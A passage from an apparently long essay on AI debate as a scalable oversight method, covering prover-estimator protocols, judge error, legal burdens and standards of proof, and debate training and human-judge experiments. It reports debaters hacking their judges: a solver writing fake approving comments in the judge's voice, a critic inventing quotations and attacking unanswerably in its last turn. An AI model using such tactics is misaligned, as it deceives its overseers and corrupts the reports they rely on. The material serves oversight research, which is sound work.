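Another way to handle fuzzy judgement is to accept only arguments that hold up despite some mistakes. In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debaters repeat these steps on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, and loses points if she names the wrong direction. Each round also checks Bob's new probabilities against his previous one.

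This protects Bob from obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In earlier protocols, Bob had to find the false one, but here he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points once in ten, so on average she gains nothing.

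Bob could attack even an honest argument by slightly doubting ten true subclaims and then rejecting a conclusion that needs all ten. The theorem's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The original definition, which used conditional probabilities, left an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 revision fixed.

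Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most studies support it. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be unsound to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If 50 of the 99 support the drug, one unsound study is enough, and ρ is 50.

An honest Alice who has only unstable arguments for a true answer can lose, so the protocol will fail on some questions even when both debaters know the answer. But Bob doesn't need stability to defeat a false argument, so the stability assumption affects the protocol's usefulness but not its safety.

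*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes stability a rule that Bob can enforce. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob can win by showing that her argument is more sensitive to errors than the rules allow, or he can pick a subclaim at random for the next round. If Alice is wrong about the majority in the 66-study case, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim. In the 50-study case, his chance may be only one in 50. These chances multiply with each level, so over three levels Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a false claim is only one in 64 if ρ is 4, and one in 125,000 if ρ is 50. The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask human judges questions.

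Rejecting sensitive arguments makes sense for vague questions. Suppose 66 studies clearly support the drug and ten of the others are borderline. However the judge classifies those ten, "most studies support it" is true, so the claim holds on every acceptable way of drawing the line. If only 50 studies support the drug and one of them is borderline, the conclusion depends on how the judge classifies that one study, and Bob can win by pointing out this sensitivity.

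The rule helps much less with contested questions. Suppose Alice's case for the younger patient depends entirely on the premise that extra years of life outweigh an equal claim to treatment. The conclusion is then wrong exactly when the premise is wrong, so ρ is 1, the lowest value for any argument that can fail, and Bob has no objection to make. He sends the debate to that premise, and the judge has to rule on it. Both protocols represent human judgement as a fixed function that answers "yes" or "no" to every question. The debate would therefore reach the exact point of disagreement, but the protocols would treat it as a matter of fact and leave no room for reasonable people to differ.

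Errors that occur together are a further danger. Suppose each of the 66 supporting studies has a 5% chance of being unsound. If their flaws are independent, the chance that 17 or more are unsound is less than one in a million. If the studies share a method that sometimes fails, the chance could be as high as 19%. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that debate has no good solution for combining correlated evidence. They are writing about safety assessments of new AI systems, in which experiments share assumptions and the AI agents running them share weights and training data.

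Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, report a proof that enough independent evidence always yields a stable argument, although the proof predates the corrected definition. They ask whether a human judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. In the comments, Beth Barnes objects that the condition, as it then stood, ruled out any argument whose steps must all be right. Jacob Pfau suggests testing the protocol on whether a textbook used one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau is unsure what would count as independent evidence of that.

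### Assuming that the judges are right

All of these protocols rely on people to judge the last claim correctly. In their safety case from the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl and colleagues call this the assumption of "good human input". It requires both that people's judgements have limited systematic error compared with reality and that the AI model imitating those people during training has limited systematic error compared with their judgements.

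Developers could test the first claim with trial debates. In mathematics they could compare judges' verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly. Where nobody knows the answers, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that the verdicts look roughly reasonable and avoid known biases. They accept that unknown biases could remain.

"Error compared with reality" has a clear meaning when the question is whether the agent saw the failing test, but not when it is whether a man of 181 centimetres is tall. The safety case excludes value judgements, which removes many contested questions but leaves vague ones. One of its sample tasks is to find an "appropriate" rule for storing context in a piece of software. Two competent engineers could disagree about which rule is appropriate even if they expected the same performance from every rule. Buhl and colleagues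 also note that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, does not stop a debater from changing a term's meaning between subclaims.

Judges can be reliable even when a question uses vague terms. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't say precisely how they know. The harder tasks lack clear criteria, and people also judge them badly. One example is working out what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety.

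*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes the weaker assumption that judges are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The protocol lets Bob overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share of questions, and Alice wins only if her argument survives. Developers could adapt this to vague questions by letting Bob settle a fixed share of the borderline calls in his own favour. If Alice still won, her win would not depend on how those calls were settled.

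However, it is hard to say which questions this share should cover. Judges might be wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters might steer most debates to those questions. Developers can see which questions the debaters end up asking, but not how often the judges get them right. One reader asked how to measure ε without knowing the correct answers. The reply suggested comparing the judges with larger and more expert teams, or raising ε until the system stops making progress and then lowering it slightly. A better team can catch a misread log, but on a borderline case it may only confirm that informed people split 52 to 48.

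Each wrong verdict can also cause many mistakes in training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it one verdict at a time. They construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. With *d* = 20, ten wrong verdicts could cause about 200 mistakes, depending on the constant.

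The error rate in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each example, can fall towards the share of wrong labels, but in learning from debate it may never get that low. The proof uses specially built problems, so real training may be less fragile. But if judges have to vote on borderline or contested questions, their verdicts can contradict each other, and the debaters will learn from them as if all were correct.

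## Who has to prove what, and how does that change the verdict?

When a debate leaves the judge unsure, the burden of proof decides the verdict. Two judges can read the same transcript, both think an answer 70% likely to be right, and still reach opposite verdicts, because one required proof that the answer was right and the other required proof that it was wrong. Courts have detailed rules about this because, as Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, a judge may not leave a case undecided because it is unclear. If the evidence is insufficient, the side with the burden of proof loses. An AI debate with only two possible verdicts also places the burden of proof on one side, even if its designers never specified which.

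### Persuasion, production and tactics

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for several different duties. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, separate three of them:

- The burden of persuasion falls on the side that loses if the judge is still undecided after hearing everything.
- The burden of production falls on the side that has to offer some evidence before the judge will consider a point at all.
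- The tactical burden falls on whichever side would probably lose if the hearing stopped now.

The law assigns the burdens of persuasion and production, but no one assigns the tactical burden, which can shift back and forth many times as evidence comes in.

The main example is a murder trial. The prosecution has to prove that the accused killed the victim and intended to. It does not have to anticipate every defence, so an accused who claims self-defence must produce some evidence of it, such as a witness who says the victim threatened the accused with a knife. The prosecution then has to persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence. It might call a witness who says the accused had time to run away, and the accused might reply that this witness was a friend of the victim. Each step moves the tactical burden, but the burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution.

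Civil courts treat defences differently. Suppose a woman accepts an offer and later claims there is no contract because she was insane at the time. She has to produce evidence of her insanity and also persuade the court of it. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses, whereas the accused in the murder trial who claims self-defence goes free, because a criminal court must acquit when a reasonable doubt remains.

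The developers who debated whether a coding agent deceived its user would face the same choice. Alice, who says it did, produces the log showing that the agent saw the failing test. Bob replies that the user had asked for reports that left out unreliable tests, so the omission misled nobody. He should have to produce that request, since Alice can't be expected to rule out every possible excuse in advance. If he produces it but the judge can't tell whether it covered this test, Bob wins under the criminal rule and Alice wins under the civil rule. The developers need to pick a rule before the debate, when neither side knows which one will help it.

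Prakken and Sartor note that in court, as in a critical discussion, failing to prove a claim does not prove its opposite. If Alice loses under the criminal rule, the developers have not learned that the agent was honest, and they should not train it as if they had.

### Presumption

A presumption is the answer that stands if nobody meets the burden of proof. The English logician Richard Whately brought this legal idea into the general theory of argument in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He thought existing institutions had a presumption in their favour, so anyone who wanted to change them had to give a sufficient reason. The presumption did not mean that the institutions were probably good, just as jurors presume a defendant innocent without estimating how many defendants are innocent.

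Whately warned that people can throw this advantage away. He compared them to soldiers who could hold a fortress against any attack but march out and lose in the open field. Bob makes this mistake if he tries to prove that the agent is honest when he only needs to raise doubt about whether it is deceptive.

Formal models of dialogue make the same distinction between doubting a claim and denying it. In an example from Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Paul says his car is safe, and Olga asks why. So far she has claimed nothing, but once she says the car is not safe, Paul can ask for her reasons too. The dispute is now mixed, and Van Eemeren and Houtlosser hold in *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (2003) that the only question left is who should go first. An AI debate with two fixed answers forces Bob to deny Alice's answer even if he only doubts it.

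American student debate usually gives the presumption to the team opposing a change of policy. Jacobs rejects the old textbook rule that whoever asserts something must prove it, because every argument consists of further assertions, which would then need arguments of their own. Some claims therefore have to stand until somebody challenges them.

Walton notes in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* that rival theories of how presumptions work in general have multiplied, but none is widely accepted. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) describes another controversy, over how far legal methods suit ordinary conversation or contest debate. Designers of AI debates can borrow the legal distinctions, but they will have to justify how they allocate the burdens themselves.

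### Setting the burden for each premise

An argument can have some premises that need proof and others that don't. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) presents a computer model that sets the burden of proof separately for each premise. An ordinary premise needs support from the start. An assumption stands until the other side questions it. An exception counts against the argument only if there is evidence for it.

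Suppose Alice argues that a drug trial was sound because a statistician said so. If Bob asks whether the statistician works on drug trials, it seems fair to make Alice answer. But if Bob suggests that the statistician took a bribe, he should have some evidence. Gordon and colleagues describe two rival theories about such critical questions. One holds that asking the question is enough to defeat the argument until the other side answers it, while the other requires the questioner to support the question with evidence first.

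Each theory would create a weakness in AI debate. If Bob can challenge a premise without evidence, he can ask "How do you know?" about ten premises in fifty words, and Alice might need several hundred words to answer. But if Bob always needs evidence to make a challenge, Alice can fill her argument with confident claims that he can't check. One solution comes from civil procedure, which sometimes puts the burden on the side with better access to the evidence. If Alice ran an experiment and only she has the results, she should have to show them.

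### How sure does the judge have to be?

The standard of proof sets how sure the judge must be before accepting a claim. Civil courts usually ask whether the claim is more likely true than not, and criminal courts whether it is proven beyond reasonable doubt. A standard can also come from comparing the harm of accepting a false claim with the harm of rejecting a true one, as John Kaplan did for trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968).

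Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is therefore better when

(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *R*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is a probability of 0.5. Suppose a company is debating whether its new model is safe to release, and releasing an unsafe model would be nine times as bad as holding back a safe one. The threshold for accepting "The model is safe" is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. A judge who puts the probability at 0.7 should reject the claim, because the expected loss is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 from releasing the model and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from holding it back.

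Suppose the company instead tests the claim "The model is unsafe" and keeps the same standard. The judge gives this claim a probability of 0.3, so it fails too. If the company releases every model that nobody has proved unsafe, it will release this one.

| Claim under debate | Standard | Judge's probability | Verdict | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is safe. | 0.9 | 0.7 | Rejected | Holds the model back |
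| The model is unsafe. | 0.9 | 0.3 | Rejected | Releases the model |
| The model is unsafe. | 0.1 | 0.3 | Accepted | Holds the model back |

The judge's opinion of the model is the same in all three rows. The decision in the second row is wrong because the company kept the 0.9 threshold for a claim with different costs. Wrongly accepting "The model is unsafe" costs 1 and wrongly rejecting it costs 9, so the threshold should be 0.1, and both wordings then lead to the same decision. It is odd to say that a judge "accepts" a claim that is only 30% likely, so it would be clearer to attach the standard to the action and have the company release the model only if the judge is at least 90% sure that it is safe.

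Judges may not apply a standard of proof as intended if it is stated only in words. In *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof* (1985), Kagehiro and Stanton gave mock jurors in civil cases one of three standards from American law. Some jurors received the usual legal definition and others a percentage (51%, 71% or 91%). Verdicts for the plaintiff became less common as the standard rose, but only among jurors given percentages. This is a reason to state the standard as a percentage when instructing the judge of an AI debate.

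A numerical standard is useful only if the judge's probabilities are accurate, though. Linna and Linna warn that language models are often overconfident and so may not recognise that the evidence is too weak. Suppose an AI judge says it is 95% sure that a model is safe, but only 80% of such judgements are right. It will approve the release under the 0.9 standard. At 80% accuracy, however, releasing the model has an expected loss of 1.8, compared with 0.8 for holding it back.

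### What happens to an unsure judge in different protocols

Many experiments use a symmetrical protocol like the one in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, where two debaters defend two possible answers to a question and neither answer is the default. Both debaters have the same burden of proof, so a judge who can't decide between them has to guess. This is reasonable if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. It is a poor way to decide whether to release a model, because a judge who leans only slightly towards "safe" will still vote "safe".

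Symmetry also works less well when debaters choose their own answers. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that two debaters often proposed nearly the same solution, then agreed or argued over superficial details. The team switched to a protocol in which one debater proposes a solution and the other criticises it.

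When a critic challenges a solution, the judge has to accept or reject one answer, so the burden of proof usually falls on whoever proposed it. The set-up can also create an unintended presumption. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that judges can become more likely to agree with the proposer when they hear only one side. Accuracy can hide this. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts every one is 80% accurate but catches no errors. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally and would give this judge only 44%. A developer choosing a standard of proof also needs to know how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, since the two mistakes can have very different consequences.

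Other rules let an argument stand if nobody challenges it, as in student debate and some civil courts. Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, studied formal disputes in which a player wins when the other has no legal reply left. He asked whether such a protocol is sound, meaning that a winning argument is justified by what the players said, and fair, meaning that a player whose argument is justified in this way can win. Some protocols have both properties when all the information is available at the start, but not when players add information during the dispute. For example, if each turn may answer only the turn before it, a fact introduced late may refute an early argument that nobody can return to. Prakken also defined a protocol that keeps both properties as information changes.

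Soundness in this sense is relative to what the debaters said, so a sound win can still rest on a mistake they share. In several kinds of civil case, arguments that neither side has made are legally irrelevant, which is fair because both sides had the chance to make them. AI developers care more about getting the right answer than about fairness to the debaters, so a judge who spots an error that both debaters missed should take it into account in the verdict.

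### Training a solver against a critic

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues used a solver and a critic, and trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems. This was slightly more than the trained model could solve at the start, but the trained model soon overtook the judge.

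Each debate ran as follows:

1. Alice wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob, played by the same model, read the solution and wrote a critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct.
4. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. If six votes went to Alice, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.

The judge's instructions set a burden of proof. Alice could use standard undergraduate mathematics without proving it, but if she relied on a more advanced result without proving it in full, the judge had to mark her solution incorrect. The rule guards against invented theorems, which a weak judge might not recognise as false. But it also requires the judge to treat a solution as wrong when Alice has only failed to prove part of it. The answer key compared only final answers, so when a judge used the rule to reject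 a correct answer, the researchers counted that as a mistake.

Bob was trained with two different sets of instructions. Under the "Honest Broker" instructions, he was to confirm a correct solution and point out only errors that changed the answer. Under the "Incentive-Aligned" instructions, he was to give the strongest evidence against Alice. If he found no error, he was to show the judge which part of her solution most needed checking, without suggesting that she was right. Under both sets, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because every vote for Alice reduced his reward.

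The main comparison was with training in which Alice faced the judge alone. She learned to exploit the judge, for example by writing comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary Bob that approved her solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions did this. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

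Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training directly on the answer key gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point difference comes from four training runs with a critic and three without. Stable accuracy matters more in practice than peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

This result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early experiments without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards verbose critiques. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that training debaters will normally lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players, but they acknowledge that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle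 error.

The burden of proof helps explain why length was so valuable to Bob, the critic. He needed only one doubt that the judge could not dismiss, while Alice had to survive all of them and, in the main protocol, could not reply. Even with the length limit, one of Bob's two main tactics was to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won him a few votes but seldom a majority. The judge can usually see that such a complaint does not affect the answer to a mathematics problem, but it might be the most useful thing Bob could say about a question that really is ambiguous.

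A second experiment weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began to bluff, making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely saying that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy in the main experiment. A reply had not helped with the stronger judge. Developers with a weak judge should therefore be wary of leaving a critic's accusations unanswered.

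### When the critic raises the standard

Wells and colleagues found a less encouraging result with a similar protocol. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions were difficult competition problems from the MATH dataset. As training went on, the proposer became more accurate, but the judge rejected correct solutions more often.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, often for falling short of a complete proof. In the four-turn version, it also learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct and then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The harsh critiques swayed a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, more slowly and less often.

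The complaint about incomplete proofs in effect raised the standard of proof. A solution can reach the right answer and still leave out steps, so the critic could truthfully call most correct solutions incomplete and persuade the judge to reject them. Telling the judge exactly what the proposer has to prove would make this harder for the critic. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide based on the final answer, though their rule about outside results could be exploited in a similar way.

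The training method may explain why the proposer kept improving while the judge got worse. For each problem, Wells and colleagues ran eight debates and compared each proposer's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and a harsh judge accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the others. The average reward is 0.2, so a correct solution earns, on average, 0.1 more than that and an incorrect one 0.1 less. A lenient judge who accepts 80% and 60% gives correct solutions the same advantage. The proposer can therefore learn from a judge who is far too strict, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. But anyone who uses the harsh judge's verdicts to decide which solutions are correct will reject 70% of the correct ones.

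Wells and colleagues blame the critic's behaviour mainly on the fact that the critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution and that it speaks last. Both were also true in the main protocol of Kenton and colleagues, where the judge remained fairly reliable. But Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to at most 150 words, while Wells and colleagues allowed about 768 tokens (several hundred words) per turn. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and harder problems. Wells and colleagues ran each version only once, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered most. They suggest penalising a critic whose complaint the proposer can show to be baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

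It is also unclear how much the critic needs training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to each of ten coding problems and keeping those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, this produced solutions that won more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Optimising the critic as well brought only small gains, which could have been due to chance. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, however, untrained critics did no better than no critic.

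### Who has to find the flaw?

The problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, is partly a dispute about the burden of proof. Alice gives a long argument for her answer. Bob says it must contain a mistake, but he doesn't know where. Alice replies that a mistake is very unlikely and that Bob should find one if he wants the judge to reject her answer.

In one version of this debate, Alice is right and Bob is bluffing. In another, her answer is false and Bob is right, but neither of them can locate the flaw. The judge can hardly tell the two apart, because any step the judge checks will be correct in the sound argument and almost certainly correct in the flawed one. If Bob has to find the flaw, he will sometimes lose when he is right, and a false answer will win. Requiring Alice to show that there is no flaw anywhere would instead make her lose some debates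 in which her answer is true.

Bob's general doubt can be reasonable even when no single step looks bad. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about physics puzzles and reached around 30 steps before the arguments were half finished. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs 30 independent steps. The whole argument has a 74% chance of being sound if each step is 99% likely to be right, but only a 29% chance if each is 96% likely. The judge would have to tell 99% from 96% on every step, which few people could do.

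A critic's failure to find a flaw is evidence that an argument is sound, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the critic was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose the judge initially thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If Bob would find an existing flaw 90% of the time and reports none, the chance that the argument is sound rises to 91%, just above the 0.9 standard. If he would find one only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 53%.

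Barnes and Christiano give an example in which the judge could make this distinction. One debater shows that a 617-digit number has factors by running a quick test and proving that the test works. The other says there are no factors below a certain size and none above it. Each claims that the opponent's case contains an error somewhere. But checking the proof of the test is far easier than finding the factors, and the honest debater can explain this. The failure to find an error in the proof is therefore stronger evidence than the failure to find one in the other argument. Barnes and Christiano saw no such difference between sound and obfuscated arguments in the physics puzzles they studied.

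Developers could estimate how good a critic is by planting known errors in correct arguments and counting how many it finds. They could then require Alice to prove every step except in the kinds of argument where the critic does well. This would work only if the planted errors were as hard to find as real ones. Under the stability requirement in newer protocols, Alice must instead offer an argument that can hold up despite a few errors.

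Knowing an answer is easier than proving it to somebody else. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check. Kenton and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained Bob to judge Alice's answers, which he learned to do well when rewarded for judging correctly, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A heavy burden of proof will therefore exclude some true answers that the debaters know, even if both are honest.

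### A third verdict: "not shown"

A judge who can answer only "yes" or "no" has to give the same verdict to a claim that is probably false and to one that nobody has proved. A third verdict, "not shown", would distinguish the two. Scottish criminal courts long had a similar verdict, "not proven", which acquitted the accused just as "not guilty" did.

The verdict is most useful if developers can act on it, such as by running more tests. For the earlier model, which the judge thinks is 70% likely to be safe, release has an expected cost of 2.7 and holding it back has an expected cost of 0.7. If a further investigation would settle the matter at a cost of 0.5, the company should investigate. At that price, investigating has the lowest expected cost whenever the judge's probability that the model is safe lies between 0.5 and about 0.94. If an investigation cost more than 0.9, it would never be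 worth doing.

A third verdict, "not shown", gives debaters a new way to avoid losing. If a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and "not shown" 0, a debater with less than an even chance of winning will try to confuse the judge. Irving and colleagues saw this risk in letting debaters plead ignorance. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary debates, which did about as well as or worse than training without a critic.

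Developers could avoid this by recording the verdict separately from the reward. If Alice has the burden of persuasion and the judge is left unsure, she still loses the points, but the developers record the verdict as "not shown". Bob gains no more from that label than he would from "false". Alice still has a reason to give better evidence, and the developers do not mistake her failure to persuade the judge for proof of the opposite answer. In the mathematics experiment, a correct answer that relied on an unproved theorem would have received this label.

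The judge should also say what is missing. In the debate about the coding agent, "not shown" might mean that the developers lost the log, that the judge could not follow a technical argument, or that nobody had chosen a definition of deception. Recovering the log would solve only the first problem, and a better judge would solve only the second. "Not shown" would be the wrong verdict for a borderline case such as the man of 181 centimetres, because no further evidence could settle the case.

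## Do human judges find the right answer when there is one?

Human judges have usually found the right answer more often after a debate, but the benefit has varied widely. They did best when the debaters could quote a text that the judges could not read. In a 2026 experiment with no hidden text, people who judged alone ended with accuracy only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

### From reading tests to hidden texts

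After OpenAI's physics debates, researchers turned to reading comprehension, where accuracy is easier to measure, but the first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with each story of about 5,000 words. Short excerpts helped them, but adding the writers' arguments did not help further. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments and gave a smaller group of proven judges five minutes. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone and 72.2% with both excerpts and arguments, a difference small enough to be chance.

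Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 by hiding the story from the judges and letting human debaters quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, although the difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In 2024, Khan and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar set-up with models they had optimised to be persuasive. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* gives their AI judges' accuracy as 76%, compared with 54% without a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) puts the human judges' accuracy as high as 88%. Kenton and colleagues also tried tasks in 2024 with nothing hidden from the judge. Quanta Magazine's report that debate always improved accuracy seems to be true only in comparison with consultancy. According to Carro and colleagues,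 when no text was hidden, debate was little better than having judges answer directly, and it sometimes made them less accurate.

A hidden text makes the judge's job easier in one respect, because the judge knows that the quotations are genuine and each debater has a reason to find the passage that helps its side. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates the judge got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Debate may therefore help partly by bringing out evidence from both sides, even if neither side refutes the other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an AI judge was right on 82.5% of the easier questions after a debate, and on 82.2% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other. On harder questions, debate had a slightly larger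 lead, 65.7% to 62.0%.

### An experiment with unfamiliar facts

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment with 507 people. Their paper was accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as bioprinted organs and controlled nuclear fusion. For each development, they wrote one true and one false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false in each pair.

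A person who judged a debate alone went through four steps:

1. Choose between the two general statements.
2. Choose between two specific statements and rate confidence from 0 to 100.
3. Read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to 100 words per turn.
4. Choose between the specific statements again and give a new confidence rating.

Other participants read a consultancy instead of a debate, answered a related question after the debate, or discussed the debate with other judges. The researchers later grouped individual judges into threes and calculated how each trio would have voted.

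| Condition | Number judging | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote after a debate | 72 trios | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence after a debate | 72 trios | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Among the 92 people in the second row, 19 changed from a wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse. This is good evidence that the debates did more than make people doubt their first answers. If everyone had guessed at random after the debate, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, but about half of the 38 people who started out right would have ended up wrong.

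The judges' final accuracy is much less impressive than their improvement. Only 53 of the 92 judges (58%) ended up with the right answer. With so few judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so their true accuracy could be 50%. The nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance. The consultancy group started ten points higher, which left it less room to improve.

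Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, even though their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68. High confidence after a debate was still a useful sign that a person was right. When the researchers pooled people who judged alone with those who would go on to a group discussion, 61.3% were right after the debate. Among those who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, but they gave only 28% of the judgements. A developer could accept these high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to better judges.

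### How the mix of judges changes the result

Carro and colleagues wanted about half of their judges to start with the false general belief. This let them see whether debate corrects mistaken people and whether it misleads people who are right. When one group was too large, they randomly removed some of its members. The groups were already fairly even, so the removals probably changed the results little, but the choice of topics and judges still determines the baseline.

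In the main debate condition, judges who started with the true general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2% accuracy on the specific question. Those who started with the false belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more often than right. The overall result is an average of the two groups, so it depends on their sizes. With the same group results, overall accuracy would have risen from 53% to 65% if 80% of the judges had started with the true belief, and from 28% to 50% if only 20% had. Debate would look much more helpful in the second case, although the judges would do no better than guessing.

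A company can't infer its own judges' accuracy from the headline figure alone. It would also need to know how many of them start out mistaken, which is hard to find out when nobody knows the right answer.

### Why the debaters had to keep to a general stance

Carro and colleagues also required the debater defending the true specific statement to argue from the true general statement throughout, and the opponent to argue from the false one. Because developers train language models to be truthful, the researchers worried that two copies of a model would otherwise drift towards the same position and express it in different words.

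One of their pairs shows how this could happen. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it publicly funded research into such flights, then decided they weren't viable. But the US government did pay to develop a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. Without the extra rule, Alice could describe the ban and Bob could describe the cancelled project, and neither would have to deny anything the other said. A stasis theorist would say they had no issue for the judge to decide.

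The rule creates an issue by requiring Bob to maintain that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably reach the speed of sound. Alice can refute this by pointing to Concorde. But the rule also makes the false side easier to beat by taking away Bob's most defensible argument. A judge who learns that Concorde carried passengers can then pick the right statement without learning much about American policy. This may be why people who answered a related question did about as well as those who answered the one they had read about, although their 58.4% was not clearly above chance either.

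Even the true statement is open to dispute. In a debate the researchers print as an example, the debater defending the statement dates the ban to 1973 and Concorde's first commercial service to 1976. On those dates, whether the ban constrained an "existing market" depends on whether a market can exist before any airline has started flying. The researchers acknowledge that no subject experts checked the statements.

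Anyone writing questions for a debate should therefore make sure the two answers can't both be true. The simplest way is to use a claim and its denial, such as "The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973" and "It did not."

### Controversial claims with an answer key

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people held strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks work. The participants judged 121 claims from a dataset whose makers had checked each claim against scientific articles. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. The judges could question the debaters but could not look up the sources.

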